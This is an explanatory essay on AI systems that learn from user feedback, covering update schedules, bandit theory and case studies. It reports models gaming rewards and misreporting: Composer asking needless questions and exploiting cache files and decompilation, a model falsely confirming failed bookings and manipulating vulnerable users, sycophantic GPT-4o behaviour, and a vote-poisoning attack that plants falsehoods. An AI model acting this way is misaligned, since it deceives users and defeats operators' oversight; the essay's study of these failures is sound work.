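Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage from data collection to the reward formula can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done, while in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

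That last condition is the difficulty, because both of Composer's faults arose where the reward did not capture what users wanted. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance couldn't affect training. Some users presumably disliked the needless questions too, but Cursor says it discovered that problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which engineers can also do in a simulation.

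Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the announcement of a later model, describes two exploits in simulated training, where the task was to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case the model recovered part of the deleted code's definition from a leftover cache file, and in the other it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an interface. Staff found and diagnosed both with the help of automated monitoring tools. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE*, which describes a training system for coding agents, reports a close parallel to the broken tool calls. Without involving any users, researchers passed 13 deliberately malformed calls through four public training frameworks, and most of the calls still ran because the software repaired them. A model could therefore earn a reward for a session full of invalid commands.

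Still, the claim has some support. Snowflake also found that nearly a third of the tasks in the public datasets it audited accept a wrong fix. An automatic test will keep accepting that fix, but a user whose program still crashes can complain. Live training also avoids a mismatch that Cassano describes, in which a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and try tricks there that it doesn't use in production.

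Real users therefore help most against exploits that harm them quickly and visibly, if the reward counts their complaints. They help much less against code that works today but fails in six months, or against flattery, which they may reward.

### Longer tasks set a minimum cycle

Composer's users typically reacted within an hour of a suggested edit, because most tasks were short. An agent that works alone for half a day has to wait half a day for feedback. If feedback arrives after $H$ hours, and collecting, training, testing and release take another $L$ hours, a fully on-policy cycle can't be shorter than $H + L$. With $L = 4$, the minimum is 5 hours when $H = 1$ and 16 hours when $H = 12$. An operator could still release every five hours, but feedback that took a day to arrive would be about a version roughly five releases old.

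The operator also couldn't safely ignore tasks that run past a cutoff. That would leave mostly short tasks in the training data and repeat the broken-tool-call mistake, because a model could escape a penalty by taking too long. Cassano expected Cursor to lengthen its cycle for this reason, but at the time of the interview the company was still shortening it because a fast cycle made it easier to find stable training settings.

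Longer tasks also change what a model can learn from feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. That judgment helps to decide whether the whole job went well, but it is a poor guide to which step went wrong. In an example from Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5, one failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. In simulated training, Cursor addressed this by inserting a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, and observing how the hint changed the model's choices. It then trained the model to make similar choices at that step without the hint. This only works if something other than the final judgment identifies the faulty step.

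### Later versions and other systems

Cursor has since moved towards longer tasks. Its Projects feature tracks work over months and delegates it to thousands of subordinate agents, according to *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on November 30. Cursor says the training of Grok 4.7, which it developed jointly with SpaceX, was weighted towards problems that take many hours.

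It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. The Composer 2.5 announcement covers simulated training and doesn't mention live feedback, although a launch post may have left it out. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), Cursor removed the pages for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 from its documentation in July, including the page for the model in the published A/B test.

Some other systems also learn from live conversations but run more checks between versions. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that handles part of a company's real traffic. Software inspects the conversations for failures and sends only those caused by the model to training. Other failures lead to repairs elsewhere in the system. A new version must pass a simulated test, an inspection of its conversations in that test, and then a comparison with the current version on live traffic. The simulated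 cases stay fixed, so a higher score can't be due to customers asking easier questions. A less reliable report, from the website Aigazine, describes a weekly cycle of feedback, training and A/B tests for the chatbot model Grok 4.20.

Research on repeated updates is at an earlier stage. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trained models on one batch of logs, deployed them on new tasks, and trained them again on the feedback they received. Every method improved in both rounds. But the feedback came from a simulated user, which Jackson and colleagues consider the hardest part of the environment to imitate, and the experiment was too short to show what happens after two hundred rounds. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar cycle that would reinforce itself, with better models producing better data. The opposite can also happen. As Composer asked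 clarifying questions and edited less, each new batch would have contained fewer edits to learn from.

*Position* (2026) argues that deployed systems should learn continually, and that relying on people to decide when and how to update them wastes feedback the systems already receive. Cursor's cycle needed little human judgement about when to update, but people still had to notice that the reward was teaching the wrong behaviour and rewrite the reward twice.

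## Who can game a system that learns from its users?

Both users and the model can game such a system. Users can give dishonest ratings, and the model can learn behaviour that earns good ratings without helping anyone, as Cursor's Composer did by asking needless questions. An operator can try to find and delete dishonest ratings, but that won't stop the model from learning to please honest users without helping them.

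### Users who steer the system

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Fortune (2016) described Tay as getting smarter as people talked to it and adapting its speech to each of them. Within hours it was posting racially and politically charged messages. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, and the company apologised two days after the launch.

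Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reports that Tay would post whatever users wrote after "repeat after me", which is only copying. According to eWeek, Tay later produced offensive messages of its own, but the press accounts don't show how much users had changed the underlying model.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence from a controlled experiment. It tested whether one ordinary user, with only prompts and votes, could make a model repeat a falsehood to everybody. Such a user can't write training examples and can only rate the model's answers. But the user can influence those answers through prompts, then upvote the ones that contain the falsehood.

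Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. They used KTO, a method that trains a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The falsehoods were about invented things, such as an animal called a wag. In a multiple-choice test, the model preferred the false answer 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the variant of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so an operator who checked only the new model's overall ability would probably have missed the attack.

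Adding honest feedback reduced the effect of malicious ratings, but less than proportionally. In a test with false financial news, 1,000 malicious ratings among 2,000 ordinary ones raised the model's preference for the false answer from 27% to 85%, an increase of 58 percentage points. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the malicious share of the data fell from 33% to 9%, but the preference still rose from 32% to 73%, an increase of 41 points.

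This is probably because the ordinary ratings were about other subjects and came from a dataset that Zephyr's makers had already used, so they did little to train the model to reject the false news. On a real service, honest users would also ask about Apple or the Federal Reserve and vote down the false answers, but few would do so for an obscure topic.

The multiple-choice results also exaggerate what users would see. On a poster for the 2026 conference version, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues report that the planted claims appeared 8% to 11% of the time when the model wrote its own answers, compared with 65% to 87% in multiple choice. The lower rate is still a serious fault if the claim is that the stock market has crashed. The 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* also found the effect with a second common training method, so it isn't limited to KTO. It's unclear how well the attack would work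 against a commercial chatbot, because most companies don't disclose how they filter feedback. Limiting how many votes count from each account would at least force the attacker to open more accounts.

### What a robust average can resist

Operators can also combine ratings in a way that limits the influence of extreme ones. Suppose that 1,000 people rate a single setting, such as how formal a chatbot should be (all numbers in this example are invented). The right value is 0. The 950 honest ratings are spread normally around it with a standard deviation of 1, and 50 colluders all submit +10. The mean moves by

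$$\frac{50 \times 10}{1000} = 0.5.$$

The median $m$ is the value with 500 ratings below it. All of those are honest, so $950\,\Phi(m) = 500$, where $\Phi(m)$ is the share of honest ratings below $m$. This gives $\Phi(m) \approx 0.526$ and $m \approx 0.07$. The colluders have moved the median about one seventh as far as the mean. If they submit +1,000 instead, the mean moves by 50 and the median stays at 0.07, because it depends on how many ratings are above it, not how far above they are.

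As a compromise, the operator can use a trimmed mean, discarding the highest 100 and the lowest 100 ratings and averaging the other 800. The result then shifts by about 0.09. Trimming removes the colluders' ratings, but it also removes more low ratings than high ones from honest users, which leaves a small bias.

The median moves further as the colluders' share grows, by 0.32 if they are 20% of the raters and by 0.97 if they are 40%. Once they are a majority, they can put it wherever they like. They only need a majority among the people who rate one topic, so 50 colluders could control the median for answers about a small company that five honest users have asked about. Hilel and colleagues' attacker was in a similar position, as the only person rating answers about wags.

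Robust averages have drawbacks even when there is no attack. If honest ratings are normally distributed, a median needs about 57% more ratings than a mean to be equally precise. A median also treats an honest minority just like a dishonest one. If 5% of users report that a new version gives dangerous medical advice, the operator should investigate, but their reports would barely change the median.

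The median of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes is nearly useless, since it only shows which side has the majority. But nobody can cast an extreme vote, so if 60% of the 950 honest users approve of an answer and all 50 colluders do, approval rises only to 62%. The larger danger is that one person casts many votes or concentrates them where few others vote.

### What waiting can do

A larger batch dilutes dishonest ratings if their number is fixed, but not if they make up a fixed share of the batch, as with the exaggerated reports in the tracking model. With the same invented ratings as before, the mean shifts as follows.

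| Ratings in the batch | Shift from 50 colluding ratings | Shift if 5% of ratings are colluding | Typical random error from the honest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.003 |

Waiting therefore works well against one person with a grudge, but not against a campaign that grows with the service or a fault in how people rate, such as a steady preference for flattery. In those cases a larger batch can mislead the operator, because the random error shrinks and the wrong answer looks more certain.

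Frequent small updates expose a system to bursts. Suppose that a system moves its setting 1% of the way towards each rating, and that honest ratings average exactly 0. If the 50 colluders all vote in a row, they push the setting to

$$10\,(1 - 0.99^{50}) \approx 4.$$

After another 500 honest ratings, the error is below 0.03. In a batch of 1,000, the same votes cause an error of only 0.5, but it lasts until the next batch. If the next batch comes 1,000 ratings later, the errors add up to 500 under either schedule, because each rating has the same total influence over time. The burst still does more damage if large errors are disproportionately harmful. Measured by the sum of squared errors, it is about four times as bad. The colluders can also time the burst, for instance just before an election.

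Waiting helps mainly by leaving time to inspect the feedback before it changes anything. A reviewer might notice that one account has sent 200 ratings about the same obscure subject. But reviewers have to look for such patterns, because reading a random sample becomes less effective as the batch grows. A random sample of 100 ratings will almost certainly include a malicious one if 200 of 2,000 are malicious, but the chance is only 18% if 200 of 100,000 are. The strength of an attack like Hilel and colleagues' depends mostly on the number of malicious ratings, so a larger batch can reduce the chance of detecting the attack more than it reduces the attack's effect.

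### Models that learn to win approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when the users are honest but easy to please. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings of its latest version. Other language models played the users. There were four situations:

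- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as returning to drugs.
- In booking conversations, the model's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In political conversations, users' questions revealed their opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four cases. The model encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Even users who weren't gullible could give the false booking confirmations good ratings, because they rated the conversation on what they could see, and a false confirmation looked just like a real one.

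It seems unlikely that most people would reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues also made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. With just 2% of them vulnerable, the model learned to recognise these users and to behave harmfully only towards them. A simple calculation explains why a small share is enough. Suppose that vulnerable users give harmful advice +1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the opposite. Good advice for everyone earns an average of

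$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-1) = 0.96,$$

while harmful advice for everyone earns −0.96. Treating the two groups differently earns the maximum of 1. The model gets no penalty for harming the 2%, provided it can tell who they are. For the operator, the only visible change is that approval rises from 98% to 100%.

Taking the median rating wouldn't help here, since no rating is extreme or dishonest. Paid annotators would help somewhat because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

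The attempted remedies were disappointing. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer while continuing to do harm. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task it stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In some other tasks, the trained model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

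These results show that the mechanism works, but not how common it is. The users were simulated, the conversations lasted one or two turns, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The background text for vulnerable users implied that they were gullible, although a further test suggested that the exact cue didn't matter. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

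### What later work found

Experiments with real users have found milder problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly to earn "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies got one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the new reward raised Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised them by 28%. If the starting rate was exactly 0.1%, the 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

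After being trained to earn Love reactions, the model scored lower on helpfulness and safety and began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a Love reaction when they finish a pleasant conversation, so a goodbye predicts one, and the model learned to add goodbyes to increase its reward. Across ten earlier versions, none trained to earn Love reactions, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in these reactions. This was good evidence that the reward model could compare ordinary versions, but it couldn't show what would happen once training started to push the score up.

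Meta's character chatbots had a comparable problem. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model built from user traffic scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one built from internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The gap between the two reward models could have alerted the team before release, and the team now treats such a gap as a warning sign. It also tries to keep these win rates below 65%. The next three versions did better, but the 65% limit is a rule of thumb based mainly on one failure.

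Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether people's ratings are biased towards agreement by grading answers from three public collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while annotators in a project designed to represent diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The bias therefore depends partly on whom the operator asks and how.

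Even a weak bias can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that flattery increases when flattering answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. In the collection with the 10.6-point gap, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, leaving out ties, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.35 in the Bradley–Terry model. In a standard form of training, the operator sets a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, and a score difference of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of the better-scoring behaviour by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If $\beta$ were 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, the odds would rise almost sixfold, and a model that had agreed with users in 20% of doubtful cases would agree in about 60%. This assumes that the reward model learns a general preference for agreement and applies it to true and false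 claims alike, which careful data collection might prevent.

A chatbot can also become more flattering without any change to its weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An operator who carefully reviews every new set of weights could therefore still make the chatbot more flattering by giving it a memory that updates during the conversation.

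A slower schedule gives people more time to notice that a model has learned to please, but the extra time helps only if they measure something other than approval. Even after a year of favourable ratings, nobody would have discovered the false booking confirmations without checking whether the bookings existed. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering GPT-4o update even though its A/B tests had looked good.

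### Does faster updating deter gaming?

Updating a system more often may discourage people from gaming it. If a spammer needs ten hours to find a way past a filter and gains the equivalent of one hour's pay for each day the method works, the effort is worthwhile if the filter changes monthly but not if it changes daily. This argument assumes that people exploit a fixed rule, but they can also exploit the way the rule changes.

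*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from ride-sharing. The platform raised fares automatically when few drivers were available. Drivers sometimes logged off together, waited for the fare to rise, and then came back. This scheme was possible because the platform updated fares quickly.

In game theory, the leader moves first and the follower responds. Zrnic and colleagues show that how quickly each side adapts relative to the other determines these roles. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it, so the operator leads. If the operator retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages weekly, the spammers lead. A sensible spammer then hardly considers the current filter and chooses messages that will do well against the one the operator is about to train.

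Leading isn't necessarily an advantage. The researchers' regression example illustrates this, here with simple values and a marketplace as the setting. The platform predicts a seller's quality $y$ from a feature $x_0$, such as a standardised count of reviews. The true count has mean 0 and variance 1 and matches quality exactly, but all sellers can inflate it by the same amount $\mu$, up to 2. The platform's prediction is $\theta(x_0+\mu)$, so $\theta$ is how much it trusts the count. Its loss is half the average squared error:

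$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\theta)^2 + \theta^2\mu^2\right].$$

Sellers gain $\theta\mu$, the average boost to their predicted quality.

If the platform is slow, it must choose $\theta$ knowing that sellers will then inflate by the full 2. Its best choice is $\theta = 0.2$, which gives a loss of 0.40 and a gain to sellers of 0.4. If the platform is fast, it adjusts to whatever sellers do by setting $\theta = 1/(1+\mu^2)$. Sellers then gain $\mu/(1+\mu^2)$, which is highest at $\mu = 1$. Inflating more would reduce their gain, because the platform would trust the count less. At $\mu = 1$, the platform's loss is 0.25 and the sellers' gain is 0.5, so both do better than when the platform is slow.

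Updating quickly isn't always better for the operator. Zrnic and colleagues find no difference between the two orders when sellers can inflate by at most 1, and in general either side may prefer to lead or to follow. The example also rules out the obvious defence of subtracting the average inflation from every count, and it treats the sellers as one group. A single seller among thousands has almost no effect on $\theta$ and would gain by inflating the full 2. If every seller reasons this way, the fast platform also ends up at $\theta = 0.2$ with a loss of 0.40. The benefit of following depends on sellers holding back together, which the ride-share drivers managed but anonymous spammers may not.

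Similar reasoning applies to a model that learns to win approval, although Zrnic and colleagues don't discuss this case. Han and colleagues trained their model for about 10,000 steps without changing the reward weights. Because the model kept adapting to a fixed reward, the people who designed the reward were the leaders, and they had to expect that the model would learn any easy way to earn hearts.

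The marketplace example also assumes that the platform eventually learns each seller's true quality, so it can tell when to trust the count less. A spam filter's operator can often find out which messages were spam, but an operator who learns only from votes can't check whether they are accurate. If the votes on a topic are false, retraining within the hour only gets false information to users sooner.

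## What do periodic updates gain by waiting, and what do they miss?

An operator that updates in batches keeps each version unchanged while people use it. This makes testing easier, because the results still apply to the version in use. If the system changed after every rating, the version that entered a three-day safety test would be out of date before the test ended. With a fixed version, engineers can also rerun a failed request to look for the cause, or compare it with another version in an A/B test, which is hard to interpret if either version changes halfway through. If a new version turns out badly, they can restore the old one.

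Cursor's five-hour versions have these advantages too, but only briefly. Waiting longer means more people use a worse version in the meantime. Research on *bandit problems* provides ways to calculate this loss, which can be surprisingly small.

### Measuring the cost of waiting

In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") without knowing which pays best, and sees only the payout of the machine just played. For an operator, the machines could be versions of a chatbot and the payout could be whether a user is satisfied. The *regret* is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best version. Over $T$ users it is

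$$R_T = T\mu^\star - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu^{(\pi_t)},$$

where $\mu^\star$ is the best version's average reward and $\mu^{(\pi_t)}$ is the average reward of the version that user $t$ gets. If one version satisfies 80% of users and another 70%, giving the second to 5,000 people costs a regret of 500, or 500 fewer satisfied users on average.

Some regret is unavoidable because the operator has to try both versions. Detecting a gap of $\Delta$ between them takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ reactions, each adding up to $\Delta$ of regret, so the total is about $1/\Delta$. A very small gap may go undetected, but then the regret is at most $\Delta T$. The worst case is $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where both expressions equal $\sqrt{T}$. Even an operator that reconsiders after every user can't guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

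### Why a few updates can be enough

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, asked how close an operator can get to this limit with only a few batches. They were mainly interested in clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next. Their method gives each of two versions to half the users in a batch. If one version is clearly better when the batch closes, everyone gets it from then on. If neither is clearly better by the start of the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the one with the higher average so far.

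The timing of the updates is important. After $t$ users, any gap that the operator hasn't detected is probably no larger than about $1/\sqrt{t}$. If the next batch runs until user $t'$, it therefore costs at most about $t'/\sqrt{t}$. To limit the cost of every batch to the same amount $a$, the operator can close the first batch after $a$ users and each later one at $t' = a\sqrt{t}$. The closing times are then $a$, $a^{3/2}$, $a^{7/4}$ and so on, and with $M$ batches the last one closes at $a^{2-2^{1-M}}$. Setting this equal to $T$ gives

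$$a = T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}.$$

The table shows what this means for a million users, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Batches | Worst-case regret grows like | With $T$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| 3 | $T^{4/7}$ | 2,700 |
| 4 | $T^{8/15}$ | 1,600 |
| 5 | $T^{16/31}$ | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

With five batches, the operator makes decisions after about 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 641,000 users. Each additional batch roughly halves the excess in the exponent, so the number of batches needed grows only like $\log\log T$. Perchet and colleagues' formula gives about four batches for a million users and five for a trillion. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of versions. It also proves that about $\log\log T$ batches are necessary, and that choosing the dates in response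 to earlier results hardly helps.

An evenly spaced schedule does much worse. With five equal batches, the first includes 200,000 users, half of whom get the worse version. If the gap is 10 percentage points, that batch alone has 10,000 fewer satisfied users than if everyone had gotten the better version. On the uneven schedule, an operator who isn't sure until the second decision still gives the worse version to only about 22,000 people, which leaves 2,200 fewer satisfied.

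In simulated trials of 10,000 to 40,000 people, with a gap of 0.1 and normally distributed rewards, Perchet and colleagues' five-batch method did better than a standard method that used about 50 batches. The standard method did better in most other cases, but in a study that measures results six months after treatment, it could need 56 batches and take 28 years, compared with a year and a half for the uneven schedule.

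The same threshold appears when the best choice depends on the user. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds that batching unavoidably worsens learning only when there are fewer than about $\log\log T$ batches. But the operator has to remember what happened in earlier batches. According to *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026), a learner with only around $\log T$ bits of memory needs roughly as many batches as there are options. An operator that compares a hundred versions and deletes most of its records after each batch might therefore lose the benefit of waiting.

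*How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* (Sima, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar result for retraining, which creates new versions rather than choosing among existing ones as in bandit problems. If more data never makes a model worse on average, an operator can retrain after 1, 2, 4, 8 examples and so on, and make at most twice as many errors as one who retrains after every example. This takes about 20 retrainings for a million examples. Each version is used only until the amount of data doubles. Over that period, it makes at most about twice as many errors as constantly updated models made on the second half of the data it was trained on.

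If errors fall more slowly than in proportion to $1/t$, the method of Sima and colleagues needs only about $\log\log T$ retrainings, but the constant factor can be large. In their test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the formula gives three retrainings. The resulting models made three to four times as many errors as a model that took a small training step after every image. That is impressive for three retrainings, but few operators would accept it if the errors were wrong medical answers.

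### What happens when the best version changes

The results for small numbers of batches assume that each version's satisfaction rate stays constant. On the five-batch schedule, the last decision comes after 641,000 users. If the other version becomes better by 10 percentage points at user 650,000, the remaining 350,000 people get the worse version, and 35,000 fewer of them are satisfied. The operator can't notice the change, because nobody is using the other version any more.

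Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure drift by the total amount $V$ that average rewards may change over the whole period. For example, $V = 1$ allows ten changes of 10 percentage points each. One way to cope is to discard old feedback and start learning again every $n$ users. Each restart costs about $\sqrt{n}$, so all $T/n$ of them cost $T/\sqrt{n}$. Out-of-date feedback costs up to about $nV$. The two costs are equal when

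$$n = (T/V)^{2/3}, \quad\text{which gives a regret of about}\quad V^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

With a million users and $V = 1$, the operator should start again every 10,000 users, and the regret is about 10,000 instead of 1,000. Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly. If $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret, and the average regret per user doesn't shrink toward zero.

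Drift therefore makes a regular update schedule more attractive. The restarts in this calculation are evenly spaced. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that periodic resetting can achieve the best possible rate. Using only recent observations, or gradually reducing the weight of old ones, can also achieve it. But the operator has to estimate the drift to choose the right period.

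Sima and colleagues' method also retrains much more often when the distribution of examples drifts gradually. It uses about $T\gamma^{1/3}$ retrainings, where $T$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ limits how much the distribution changes at each step. With a million examples and $\gamma$ at one in a million, that is about 10,000 retrainings, compared with about 20 when the distribution doesn't change. Sima and colleagues don't prove that so many are necessary.

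Real experiments can drift this much. *AExGym* (2024), a collection of test problems for adaptive experiments, includes real data in which the best treatment changes from day to day. On data from one field experiment, a batch method that ignored such changes did 1.8% worse than dividing people evenly among the treatments, which involves no learning at all. A batch method that allowed for the changes did 0.5% better than even division.

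### What each switch costs

Users also have to get used to each new version, and the operator has to test it. This extra work hardly matters when rewards don't change over time, because Perchet and colleagues' method can work with about $\log\log T$ switches. But it can matter a great deal when rewards change unpredictably.

For example, satisfaction with a chatbot may rise and fall with holidays, outages and the news, while version B is always one point better than version A. An operator who runs only version A learns nothing about B, because the one-point difference shows up only when the operator switches. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) uses similar fluctuations, generated by a random walk, to show that a learner may need to switch often to find the better option.

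The simplest compromise is to keep one version for a block of $b$ users before reconsidering. If each switch counts as one dissatisfied user, switching adds a loss of at most $T/b$. Treating each block as a single large choice gives a regret of about $b\sqrt{T/b} = \sqrt{Tb}$. The two losses are equal at $b = T^{1/3}$, where each is $T^{2/3}$. For a million users, the blocks are 100 users long and each loss is about 10,000. Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that no method can improve on $T^{2/3}$ by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

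Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, reduces that worst-case figure by a factor of about $(\log T)^{2/3}$ with a method that switches versions up to four times at random moments within a block, instead of keeping one version throughout. The method gives more weight to feedback from just before and just after a switch, which is more informative because outside conditions have had little time to change. Its constants may cancel much of that gain in practice.

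An A/B test avoids most of the problem. Both versions run at the same time, so holidays and outages affect them about equally and the one-point difference remains visible. Dekel and colleagues' comparison supports this approach, because regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, even with switching costs, if the learner can see how every option performs in each round. But an A/B test helps the operator choose well only if it measures the right thing.

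### How often developers release updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example of a regular update cycle for language models. About once a week, the team used fresh human feedback to update both the assistant and the model that predicted people's preferences. They found that this improved the data and the models efficiently. A better assistant produces better answers for people to compare, so each week's feedback can cover mistakes that the previous week's model didn't make.

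Release dates since then suggest schedules ranging from Cursor's five hours to about ten weeks between major updates to GPT-4o. OpenAI updated its Instant models every two to three weeks in early 2026. These dates show only when users got a new version. An update might use ratings from last week or last year, and companies rarely publish which.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an account of a batch update that failed. In April 2025 it was preparing a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

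The combined model generally did well on the fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, wasn't explicitly on the list for hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company didn't require a sycophancy test before release.

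OpenAI chose to trust favourable numbers over a vague objection, and has since called this the wrong decision. That was harder to recognise at the time, since testers probably have vague doubts about many models that turn out fine. But OpenAI could have investigated the doubts before release, for instance by giving both versions a hundred bad business plans and counting how many each praised.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of uncritical praise, even for delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system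 prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

Because OpenAI had kept a fixed earlier version, it could return to a model it knew without first working out why the new one flattered people. But the faulty batch update had reached everyone within about a day. A slower release might not have helped much if OpenAI had kept relying on the same measures, because the users in the A/B test had already approved of the new model.

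### Why the separate tests missed it

OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from user ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

A simple example shows how two changes can pass separate tests and fail together (the numbers are invented). Compared with a plain answer, a flattering one scores 0.2 lower on the old reward and 0.6 higher on thumbs-up ratings. If the new reward gives 20% of the weight to ratings, the difference becomes

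$$0.8 \times (-0.2) + 0.2 \times 0.6 = -0.04.$$

After the first change, flattering answers score 0.04 lower than plain ones, so training still slightly discourages flattery. A second change, to the training data, raises the score of flattering answers by 0.1. On its own, that change would reduce their disadvantage from 0.2 to 0.1. With both changes, flattering answers score $-0.04 + 0.1 = 0.06$ higher than plain ones, so training encourages flattery.

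OpenAI tested the combined model but had no test for sycophancy, so testing every possible combination wouldn't have solved the problem by itself. Running a sycophancy test on each change separately might also have given an early warning, by showing that the penalty for flattery had shrunk from 0.2 to 0.04.

Combining changes also makes it harder to find the cause afterwards. OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the memory feature made the sycophancy stronger, but OpenAI had seen this in some cases and had no evidence that it happened broadly. Engineers could train and compare all eight combinations of three changes, but twenty changes would have more than a million combinations.

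### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to:

- include sycophancy tests in its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some models before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

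The last promise is the easiest to check, and some evidence suggests that OpenAI kept at least part of it. Its release notes for early 2026 cover fairly small updates to the Instant models and disclose the accidental change to the "Extended" setting. But that mistake shows that a small change could still go wrong for weeks, even after OpenAI had concluded there was no such thing as a "small" launch.

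The promise to block launches is harder to verify, because the public may never hear about an update that was stopped by testers' doubts, and outsiders usually don't know whether any testers objected to an update that was released. Publishing the behaviour tests that each update had to pass, along with the results and any objections that managers overruled, would make the promise much easier to check.

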